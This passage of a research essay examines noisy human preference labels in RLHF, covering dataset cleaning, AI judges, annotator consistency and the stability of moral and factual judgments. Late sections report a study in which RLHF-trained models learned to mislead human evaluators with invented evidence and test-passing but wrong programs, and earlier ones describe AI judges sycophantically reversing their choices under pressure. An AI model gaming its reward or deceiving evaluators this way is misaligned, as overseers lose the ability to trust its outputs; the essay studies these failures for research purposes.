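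Whether the votes are valid depends on what the developer wants to measure. They are good evidence of what users want from their own conversations, but poor evidence of what a chatbot should do for anyone who asks. In Coyne's terms, a developer who wants annotators to extend the company's policy should reject a vote for bomb-making instructions because it ignores that policy. If the votes are meant to carry the public's authority, the developer needs a reason to overrule them.

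Harm to other people is a good reason to overrule a user's vote for dangerous instructions, because the user doesn't speak for those who might be hurt. It is a weaker reason to overrule a vote for a sexual story about fictional adults. A developer might still exclude such stories because of its younger users or its reputation, but that product decision wouldn't mean the user's vote was a mistake.

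Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of how much users dislike refusals. Reversing a vote, as Movva and colleagues did, replaces the user's preference with the researchers' judgment. The new label may be better for training, but anyone who later uses the dataset to study human preferences would need to know which votes were reversed.

Developers could also ask users separately which answer they want and which answer a chatbot should give to anyone who sends the same request. A user could choose the harmful answer for the first question and the refusal for the second without contradicting themselves, and both labels would be valid.

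## Can bad labels be removed or replaced by AI judgments?

If bad labels make models worse, removing them should produce better models. This test is more realistic than adding artificial errors because it involves annotators' real mistakes. But the results are harder to interpret, since nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong, and researchers usually use other models to choose which ones to remove.

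### Removing the labels that reward models dispute

Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest test so far, PrefCleanBench, in *Clean First, Align Later*. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods. The committee in the table consisted of six public reward models.

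| Treatment of the data | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most of the committee disputes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the labels of those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs that the whole committee disputes | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
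| Keep only the most complex requests | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep only a varied set of requests | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Cleaning raised the score in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset and lowered it in the other 30. Removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed was the only method that raised the score on all four datasets.

Yeh and Li also tried the best method with four more base models. It raised the score for all five models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on HH-RLHF and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. It helped only three of the five on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2, and most of the changes on these two datasets were small. With Llama-3-8B and eight training algorithms, the score rose in 30 of 32 cases. The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are therefore unlikely to be luck, but a developer can't count on similar gains on other datasets.

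The low scores on PKU-SafeRLHF are harder to believe. Flipping the disputed labels halved the score, which would make sense if most of those labels had been right. But removing only the pairs that all six models disputed lowered the score almost as much, even though removing the larger group that includes those pairs raised it to 8.48. Something else may have gone wrong in these training runs, which Yeh and Li did not repeat with other models.

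### Were the labels responsible for the gain?

The last two methods in the table don't use the labels. They keep about 6,000 requests, chosen for complexity or for variety of subject. Even so, they produced more than half of the best method's gain on HH-RLHF and 33–40% of it on PKU-SafeRLHF. Better requests may explain this, or a smaller dataset may have stopped the model from over-optimizing. The obvious way to check would have been to remove pairs at random, but none of the 13 methods does this.

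Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee's majority had disputed. Many had poor requests, including greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions that gave no information about the products. Ghafouri and colleagues also found most of their non-attitudes in greetings, so the committee may be removing some labels that don't reflect a preference. But it would remove them because the answers are uninformative, so it would also remove a careful annotator's label on the same pair.

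Cleaning with the committee worked better than cleaning with GPT-4o alone. Yeh and Li suggest that this is because of pairs with two harmful answers, but the committee's advantage more likely comes from making fewer mistakes on pairs where one answer really is better. In their explanation, a single judge has to guess when both answers are harmful and therefore keeps about half of those pairs, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove them. If six models vote at random, though, at least four will oppose the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep about two thirds of those pairs.

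### Correcting labels instead of removing them

Flipping a label helps only if it is more likely wrong than right. Yeh and colleagues found that a committee of eight models disagreed with 26% of the labels in HH-RLHF. They therefore flipped only the 7% of labels that none of the models agreed with. In the harmlessness comparisons, which make up roughly a quarter of the data, they removed the pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label (about 8% of the whole dataset), because both answers were often bad. They kept the other disputed pairs, many of which were matters of taste, to preserve a range of opinions.

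They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the resulting dataset, HH-Clean. GPT-4o compared this model's answers to 100 requests with those of a model trained on the original data, and judged them better or equally good 77% of the time. With three other training algorithms, the rate was 71–73%.

A win-or-tie rate is easy to misread because ties count for both models, so two equally good models will both score above 50%. If a third of the comparisons are ties, each gets 67%. In PrefCleanBench, every method had a win-or-tie rate of at least 58% on UltraFeedback, although ten of the 13 lowered the average score on that dataset. HH-Clean's 77% would mean no improvement if 54% of the comparisons were ties. The cleaned data probably helped, but the model won fewer than three in four comparisons because the 77% includes ties.

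In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule. They trained a reward model on the human labels and flipped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. For a fairer measure, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on the original and flipped labels and compared each result with the same model before preference training. Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test requests, which gives a margin of error of around 1.5 points, so only the improvement on HH-RLHF is clear.

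The original labels had barely improved the model on HH-RLHF, so a gain of nearly five points is large. A reward model can be used to find random errors in its own training data because it learns the pattern in the majority of similar pairs, and the mislabeled pairs deviate from it. If most annotators favored flattery or length, the model would learn that bias as part of the pattern, and flipping the labels that deviate would reverse those of the annotators who had resisted it.

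### When the cleaner and the grader agree

A reward model that is biased towards long answers will flag labels that favour short ones. If the grader has the same bias, it will give higher scores to a model trained on the remaining labels, even if people wouldn't. Using a different reward model as the grader helps only if its biases come from a different source. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Yeh and Li took their committee from that leaderboard.

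They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 requests from HH-RLHF and found significant agreement. This offers some protection against the circularity, but it covers only one dataset and one cleaning method. They acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't tell how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed.

The same problem affects test accuracy. A model trained on HH-Clean ranked 83% of test pairs correctly, compared with 72% for a model trained and tested on the original data. But Yeh and colleagues had also cleaned the test set, and removing or flipping labels that conflict with reward models' predictions makes the resulting labels easier for any reward model to predict.

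Cleaning can also remove honest minority opinions. Take the earlier example of 100 labels on similar pairs, where 70 express the majority preference, 10 express a sincere minority preference and 20 are random. The majority answer gets 80 labels, which gives a fitted reward gap of 1.4. This underestimates the majority's lead, because without the random labels it would get 70 out of 80 and the gap would be 1.9. A committee that always knew the majority preference would remove the 10 minority labels and 10 of the random ones. All 80 remaining labels would then agree, and the best-fitting gap would be infinite instead of 1.9.

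### Training methods that expect errors

Researchers can also keep all the labels and change the loss so that wrong ones do less damage. The simplest way is label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as having a probability α of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)-\alpha\log\sigma(r_r-r_c)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. When α is 0, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps falling as the gap $r_c - r_r$ widens. When α is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so a single label can't push the scores apart indefinitely. At 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 1 it is flipped.

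Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, chose a different α for each pair in HH-RLHF, based on the pair's average gap across the ten reward models they had used to check the labels. New models trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest average gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next 20% were right about half the time, and most of the useful information came from the remaining 60%.

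They then set 1 − α, the probability that the recorded choice is right, to σ of the average gap. If the ten models on average scored the rejected answer higher by 1, the recorded choice was treated as only 27% likely to be right. The original label has no effect on this loss, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers also swaps the two weights and leaves the total unchanged. The new reward model therefore learns only what the ten earlier ones predicted. Averaging their predictions reduces random errors but keeps any bias that all ten learned.

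Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM, which compares each label during training with the scores the reward model gives to similar texts, and ignores the labels that fit worst. They flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well the resulting reward models predicted the original labels. SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and by less on the other two datasets. Policies trained with the new reward model also scored slightly better on safety. The score of one based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests.

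The method works best when the developer sets it to ignore a share of labels close to the true error rate, which developers know in an experiment but not in practice. It also depends on correct labels being more consistent with labels on similar texts than wrong labels are. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold when errors follow a pattern.

Changing the loss hasn't clearly helped the strongest open reward models either. Liu and colleagues found that reward models based on Gemma-2-27B all had lower average scores when trained with modified losses than with the ordinary one. They caution that this may not hold for other models.

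### Giving consistent annotators more weight

None of these methods uses the most direct evidence of a non-attitude, an annotator contradicting herself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting each annotator's share of the loss by a reliability score. The score would combine how consistent her judgments are over time, under new wording, when the responses are shown in a different order, and across related questions. No published experiment seems to have shown that filtering or weighting annotators by their own consistency improves a reward model.

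The closest recent work, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), instead judges annotators by how well they agree with each other. It estimates the true preference for each pair from the votes, calculates how often each annotator matches those estimates, uses those match rates to refine the estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It then gives more weight in DPO to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

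With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has a consistency of 1 and a three-to-two vote has 0.03. The final formula reduces this difference, so a pair with an evenly split vote still keeps at least half the maximum weight. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training. However, an annotator who consistently expresses an unusual opinion would get a low reliability score, while one who always picks the longer answer would get a high score if most others did the same.

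Asking people again is also an expensive way to clean data. Suppose 36% of choices are stable and the rest are coin tosses, which is one way to explain a 68% repeat rate. If a developer asks everyone twice and keeps only the choices they repeat, 68% of the choices remain, and 53% of those are stable. By the flip arithmetic, the value of a set of labels is proportional to the number of labels times the square of the share that are stable. The developer therefore learns about a quarter less than by asking a second person each time and keeping every answer.

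Repeated items make more sense for finding unreliable annotators. If a few people answer nearly everything at random, the developer could identify them by giving each annotator a few dozen repeated items, and could then discount thousands of their other labels. This would not catch people who consistently use a shortcut.

### Using people to check the labels

Liu and colleagues combined human and AI judgments on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on the 26 million that survived curation. People checked a small part of the data, using search engines to check facts and a language model to run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. The human labels mainly served as a test set and as examples for the language models that labelled the training data.

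In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model and compared it with the human labels. Wherever the model disagreed with a label, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs, and language models labelled these after seeing related human examples. Each human label could therefore influence many others, which is efficient when the label is right. But when an annotator had no preference and guessed, a correct reward model would appear wrong, and the team would collect more pairs like that one and show the guess to the language models as an example.

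One of the finished models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 77.1 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for the team's earlier model with 8 billion. It also scored higher than the earlier model on a benchmark of real human preferences (69.1 compared with 62.2) and on one of objectively correct answers (72.1 compared with 62.5). The last result is the best answer to the objection that the method is circular, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The new models also had far more training data, but Liu and colleagues report that experiments varying the quality and quantity of the data showed that both mattered.

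### Can AI judges replace annotators?

*RLTHF* directly compares human and AI labels. On HH-RLHF, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a win rate of 49.2%, slightly below the 51.0% for the original human labels. On the summaries, the two were almost equal, at 59.2% and 59.4%. AI labels are much cheaper, so developers would often prefer them even if they only matched human labels.

Xu and colleagues then used simulated human labels to correct the pairs that GPT-4o had most likely got wrong. With these labels on 6% of the pairs, the win rate on HH-RLHF rose to 58.1%, compared with 52.5% when the same number of labels was added at random. The simulated labels were the flipped labels described earlier, which a reward model had already made more consistent. Real annotators would be labelling the hardest pairs, where their choices are probably least stable.

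An AI judge usually gives the same answer when asked again, but this is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each. The models gave the same score all three times for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average score from nine people. A tiny, outdated model had written the answers, and stronger judges may do much better.

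Wu also tested whether AI judges would notice a swapped choice. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, but when told that it had preferred that answer, it praised it as focused and clear.

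The models could still see their earlier explanations, so noticing the swap mostly meant rereading them. When Wu had the models give only a letter at first, four of the 15 accepted significantly more swaps. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, and the median model did so 91% of the time. These weaknesses are serious in a conversation but matter less for ordinary labelling, where a developer asks the judge once and records the answer. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind current models.

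### An error in the code

AI labels can also contain simple mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the critiques and ratings for UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the answers by rating and found that some with the maximum score of 10 had scathing critiques. It identified about 2,000 faulty examples. A model trained on these labels would have learned to prefer some of the worst answers in the dataset.

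Wu writes that the corrected ratings favour a different answer in nearly half of all examples. Only 2,000 examples were reported as faulty, which seem too few to account for this. The likely explanation is that Argilla also stopped using the overall score and relied on GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Most of the changed labels would then come from a new definition of the better answer. *Helpful or Safe?* argues that reducing UltraFeedback's several ratings to a single winner forces a choice between helpfulness and safety when they conflict.

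### Predicting what a particular person wants

AI judges do worst when the right answer depends on the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested several judges on 291 pairs in which one answer used personal information, the other didn't, and the participant strongly preferred one of them. Always choosing the answer without personal information would have matched the participant's preference 55.0% of the time.

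| Judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, shown the personal information | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, without the personal information | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Small model trained on participants' choices | 72.8% |

With 291 pairs, the margin of error is almost six points, so none of the first four clearly beat the simple rule. They also shared a bias toward personalised answers. When they had the information, Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the personalised answer 81% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, while participants chose it only 45% of the time. A developer who used these judges would train a chatbot to mention personal details more often than users want.

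The better model was a plain logistic regression. A language model proposed its 12 features after reading some of the participants' choices, and the regression learned each feature's weight from human labels. It was tested only on new participants, so a few hundred human labels evidently provided information that GPT-5.2 lacked. But its strongest features were the number of headings and the length of the answer, so part of what it learned may be a shortcut rather than a considered preference.

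The limit is probably higher than the researchers suggest. They describe 72.8% as close to it because participants repeated only 73.9% of their strong choices. But if each choice matches a stable preference with the same probability, that repeat rate implies a probability of about 85%. A judge who knew everyone's real preferences would then match about 85% of their choices.

### Where developers still use human labels

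Developers have replaced human preference labels most completely in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Liu and colleagues consider such checks too simple for many other preferences. When a language model applies written rules, as in the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic, people still decide what the model should value, but they write it in one document instead of giving thousands of separate labels.

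For general helpfulness, developers' documents from 2025 show a mixture of human comparisons, AI labels that people guide and check, and ratings from users.

| Source of the training signal | Where developers have used it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks the answer | Mathematics and code | Write the problems and tests |
| A model applies written rules | Safety at OpenAI and Anthropic | Write the rules |
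| A model imitates human examples | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Label the examples and the test set |
| Annotators compare answers | Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference and Nemotron-Cascade | Judge each pair |
| Users rate answers | The withdrawn GPT-4o update | Give feedback while chatting |

As developers collect fewer human labels and use each one to guide or test many AI labels, a mistake in any human label matters more. Having fewer human labels also makes it cheaper to check them properly. A developer can't feasibly ask people twice about every pair in a dataset of 26 million, but could do so for a test set of a few thousand.

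## Do failures matter more for value judgments than for factual ones?

Ghafouri and colleagues expect invalid labels to be a bigger problem when annotators judge values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral, than when they judge facts. This could mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: value labels are invalid more often, invalid value labels are harder to detect, or invalid value labels do more damage in training.

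### How stable are moral judgments?

The most thorough repeat test of value judgments concerns kidney allocation rather than chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers analysed answers from the 52 people who gave at least 300.

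Three of the repeated questions were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and could work afterwards, while the second would gain 10 years, could not work and was morbidly obese. Nearly everyone chose the first patient. The other three were hard. For example, one patient would gain 10 years and had an elderly relative to support, while the other would gain 20 years but was obese and had waited less time. Answers split 53 to 47.

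A typical person's answers went to the patient she chose more often 99.0–99.6% of the time on the easy questions and 85.8–87.9% of the time on the hard ones. This measure tends to be higher than a repeat rate because it can't fall below 50%, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average 59%. The published averages and spread suggest that any two of a person's answers to the same hard question would match about 80% of the time.

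Few of these people answered at random. Someone who did would usually have scored below 70%, and only eight or nine people scored that low on each hard question, so at most about a fifth of the participants can have had no preference. The 53 to 47 split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people whose own answers were fairly consistent.

A study of moral dilemmas with more people and fewer repeats found similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six cases in which an agent could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, then answered again about a week later. On average, 14% of answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

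These changes were spread over many people, most of whom changed sides on at most two dilemmas. Few of the changes seem to have come from further thought, since people who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the cases accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. In a third round, people who had switched sides on a dilemma were more likely to switch again than others were to switch for the first time.

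| Judgment | People | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients, easy questions | 52 | Up to two weeks | 98–99% |
| Kidney patients, hard questions | 52 | Up to two weeks | About 80% |
| Moral dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | About 75% |
| Chatbot answers | 10 | Three days | 68% |

The repeat test in the last row, in which some answers drew on personal information, is too small and too different from the others to show that moral judgments are more stable than judgments of chatbot answers. The kidney participants may also have settled on an answer after seeing the same question so many times. But the table does not support the idea that moral judgments are unusually unstable.

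### Moral content or a close call?

People answered the easy kidney questions far more consistently than the hard ones. Both kinds decide who gets a chance to live, so moral content can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that people change their answers when the two options seem about equally good to them.

Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. The model estimates a weight $\beta_j$ for each detail, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. For patients with values $a_j$ and $b_j$, the gap between their scores is

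$$\left|\sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j-b_j)\right|$$

On the hard questions, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of this correlation is circular, because the researchers seem to have estimated the weights partly from the repeated questions, so someone who kept switching answers would tend to get a small gap. But the three hard questions made up only a tenth of each session, so this probably doesn't explain the whole correlation.

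Other explanations fit the results less well. The patients in one easy question differed in as many ways as those in the hard ones, yet people answered it consistently 99% of the time. Haste doesn't explain the inconsistency either, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. On the question that split 53 to 47, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. Participants in the chatbot study likewise repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

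However, nobody has run an experiment that varies closeness alone, and the dilemmas are some evidence that it isn't the main cause. Philosophers design dilemmas to be hard, so if closeness were the main cause, answers to them should be less stable than answers to ordinary moral questions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of 0.66 between the two rounds, which is about average for moral questionnaires. An earlier paper, Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and also found similar stability. But a questionnaire statement, such as one about loyalty, may be vague, and that could make answers to it as unstable as answers to a dilemma.

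Strong moral views are not completely stable either. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a survey of moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer.

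People noticed reversals more often when they had felt strongly, but they still missed 31% of those where they had chosen an end of the scale. The link between strength of feeling and noticing is hard to interpret, because reversing an extreme answer moves it further. For example, a 9 became a 1, while a 6 became only a 4.

People don't seem especially prone to missing swaps when the question is moral. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that in the original experiment with photographs of faces, participants had not detected 70% of the swaps even after the session. The comparable figure for the moral statements was just over half. Neither figure measures the share of people who had no preference, and the same is true of the result from Wu's test of chatbot answers.

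PRISM also gives little reason to single out value judgments, since Ghafouri and colleagues classed all its inconsistent ratings of small talk as non-attitudes. But this doesn't show which kind of content has the higher failure rate, because people are much more likely to type the same greeting twice than the same political question.

Even if labels fail only because the two answers are close in quality, value labels could still fail more often in practice. Two answers about abortion may both be accurate and well written, which makes the annotator's choice hard, whereas two answers about the boiling point of water usually differ in an obvious way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality rest on stable preferences. They would need to show that value comparisons are close more often, and no study has measured this in a real preference dataset.

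### Annotators also get facts wrong

Annotators who want the true answer can still choose a false one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording hides factual errors. They used hidden instructions to make language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in several styles. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample.

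| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, yet they reported errors in the assertive answers only about a tenth as often as the researchers did. For the cautious answers, they reported errors more than half as often as the researchers. The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50–60 answers per style, so the assertive answers may not have contained more errors than the cautious ones. But the shortfall in the crowdworkers' count is too large to be chance. The crowdworkers' figures also combine four people's judgments per answer, so some individuals may have spotted errors that the others missed.

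Assertive answers also got better overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because good answers sound more confident. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. A developer who collects only overall preferences could therefore train a model to sound sure of itself without making it more accurate.

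*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this worse. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

| Task and training reward | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after RLHF |
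|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had barely become more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. After training, the models supported wrong answers about the texts with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A reward model trained on such labels would tend to rank the wrong answer first.

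These increases are in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. People did misjudge the answers that Wen and colleagues showed them, but ordinary RLHF might not have produced answers as misleading as those.

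The error rates before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training. Experienced readers and programmers, paid to be accurate, were wrong about 31–43% of the time. The tasks were hard and the time was short, so this isn't a typical error rate for factual labels. But it shows that people can label answers wrongly even when a question has a correct answer. Both studies used models that are now far behind the best. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for an annotator to spot.

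### How can a developer tell that a label is wrong?

Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes because they had more reliable answers to compare them with. Three to five people with no time limit had decided the correct answers about the texts, and each programming problem came with an average of about 34 tests. Hosking and colleagues had their own careful checks. In each case, more time or a better tool produced a more trustworthy answer.

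For a value label, a developer can only compare one judgment with another. Repeating or rewording the question can expose an unstable answer, but not a bias that everybody shares. Suppose the instructions for the kidney study had led all participants to give too much weight to obesity. Their answers could still have been consistent over time and across people, and the researchers would have had no answer key to check them against.

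Asking the same annotator again would be just as useless against a confident falsehood, since someone who believes it today will probably believe it next week. Agreement between annotators can also mislead, because annotators who all overlook the same mistake still agree. In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues found an agreement of 0.64 on whether answers contained factual errors, which they considered good. Factual labels do have the advantage that a developer can look up the answer, but this helps only if someone does it, and checking thousands of long answers takes a lot of expert time.

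Value judgments and factual ones also overlap, because many value judgments depend on facts. Two requests about overriding a reactor's safety systems may look equally harmful to an annotator, but a nuclear engineer might know that only one describes a method that would work. Developers can check whether a method would work, but they can't check in the same way how much risk is acceptable in return for being helpful.

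Giving annotators better options, such as marking both answers as bad, may also remove some apparent disagreement about values. More labels conflicted with the reward model committee's predictions in the harmless half of HH-RLHF than in the helpful half, but this may not mean that people are worse at judging harm. The people who relabelled samples for Yeh and colleagues agreed with each other more on the harmless half, where they often marked both answers as bad. The original annotators may have thought the same but had no way to record it.

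### Do equally frequent errors do more damage?

The damage depends at least as much on whether errors are random as on whether they concern values. The kidney question that split 53 to 47 shows how little random instability can change an average. Boerstler and colleagues caution that, with answers this unstable, it is hard to be sure that most people preferred the first patient. If a share *q* of people preferred her and everyone followed their own preference 86.4% of the time, then

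$$0.864q + 0.136(1-q) = 0.529 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.54$$

Without the instability, the split would have been about 54 to 46. The small sample is a much bigger problem, because with 52 people the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, no matter how many times each person answers.

Instability matters more to a developer who wants to model one person. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. More than half of the disagreement within a person could come from having too few answers per session, because when the researchers simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, the models for different sessions still agreed only 88.6%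 of the time.

Some random errors also harm other people. If a person is indifferent between two patients, switching between them is reasonable from her point of view, but the patients care which of them she chooses. Boerstler and colleagues use this to argue that developers should model indifference explicitly when a decision affects others. The same could apply to a chatbot that gives advice on a custody dispute, where an annotator's random choice could favour one parent.

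Factual errors can do more damage than this if they favour a style. Suppose annotators compare a confident false answer with a cautious true one. They notice the error 9% of the time, which is roughly the number of errors crowdworkers found in assertive answers divided by the number researchers found. When they miss it, assume for illustration that 60% choose the confident answer because it sounds better. The false answer then wins 55% of the comparisons and gets a score 0.18 higher. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about six, so a model that gave the confident false answer 10% of the time would then give it 41% of the time.

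Replacing annotators with a program doesn't remove this distinction. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the difference between the average rewards for good and bad answers is

$$(1-b)-a = 1-a-b$$

Training still favours good answers as long as the checker's two error rates, *a* and *b*, add up to less than 1. When both equal *e*, the difference in average reward between good and bad answers is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The majority for the better answer shrinks by the same factor when a share *e* of preference labels is flipped, so random errors in a checker have much the same effect as random errors in preference labels. The checker's advantage is that a developer can measure its error rates by testing it on known answers.

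The formula offers no protection if a model learns which bad answers get approved, because *a* then rises during training. This may have happened in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, who rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People approved of the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. When the researchers instead rewarded correct answers, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The criticism of the paper's code applies here too, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often models learn this in ordinary training.

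There is little direct evidence that reward models are more sensitive to errors in value labels than to errors in factual ones. In an experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, moderate random errors lowered the safety score less than the reasoning score. This suggests the opposite, but the two parts of the benchmark were not equally difficult.

The better reason to worry more about value judgments is that developers have fewer ways to correct mistaken labels. If annotators prefer a wrong solution to an equation, developers can correct the model later in training with a program that checks answers. They may have no such check when annotators prefer advice that flatters the user, and the people who evaluate the finished model may share that preference.

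### The missing experiment

No study has yet had the same annotators judge equally difficult value and factual comparisons twice. So a researcher who finds that annotators change their answers more often on political questions can't tell whether the politics or the difficulty of the choice is responsible.

Matching the pairs would be the hard part. A group's split is a poor measure of how close the choice is for each person, because the kidney question split almost evenly while most individuals leaned clearly one way. Researchers would need to ask each annotator how strong her preference was, or estimate it from her answers to other questions, as Boerstler and colleagues did. The factual pairs would also need an answer key, and the false answer should be worded confidently in some pairs and cautiously in others.

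Each annotator would judge every pair four times, several days apart, since three answers can't distinguish random guessing from occasional errors. To tell a repeat rate of 80% from one of 75%, the researchers would need about 1,100 repeated comparisons of each kind if all the answers were independent. If each annotator judged 40 pairs of each kind and her answers had a correlation of 0.1, they would need about 130 annotators. They would also need a wide variety of pairs, because a few odd ones could otherwise decide the result.

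The researchers could then train one reward model on the value labels and another on the same number of factual labels. To compare them fairly, they would test both on new pairs that other annotators had answered consistently, and use the answer key only as an additional test of the factual model. They could then add random errors to an equal share of each training set, followed by errors that favour confident wording, and measure whether these errors harm the value model more than the factual one.

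To measure how often value labels fail in practice, the same annotators would also have to judge a random sample of pairs from an ordinary training set. Equally close pairs are not enough, because real datasets may contain more close calls about values than about facts.
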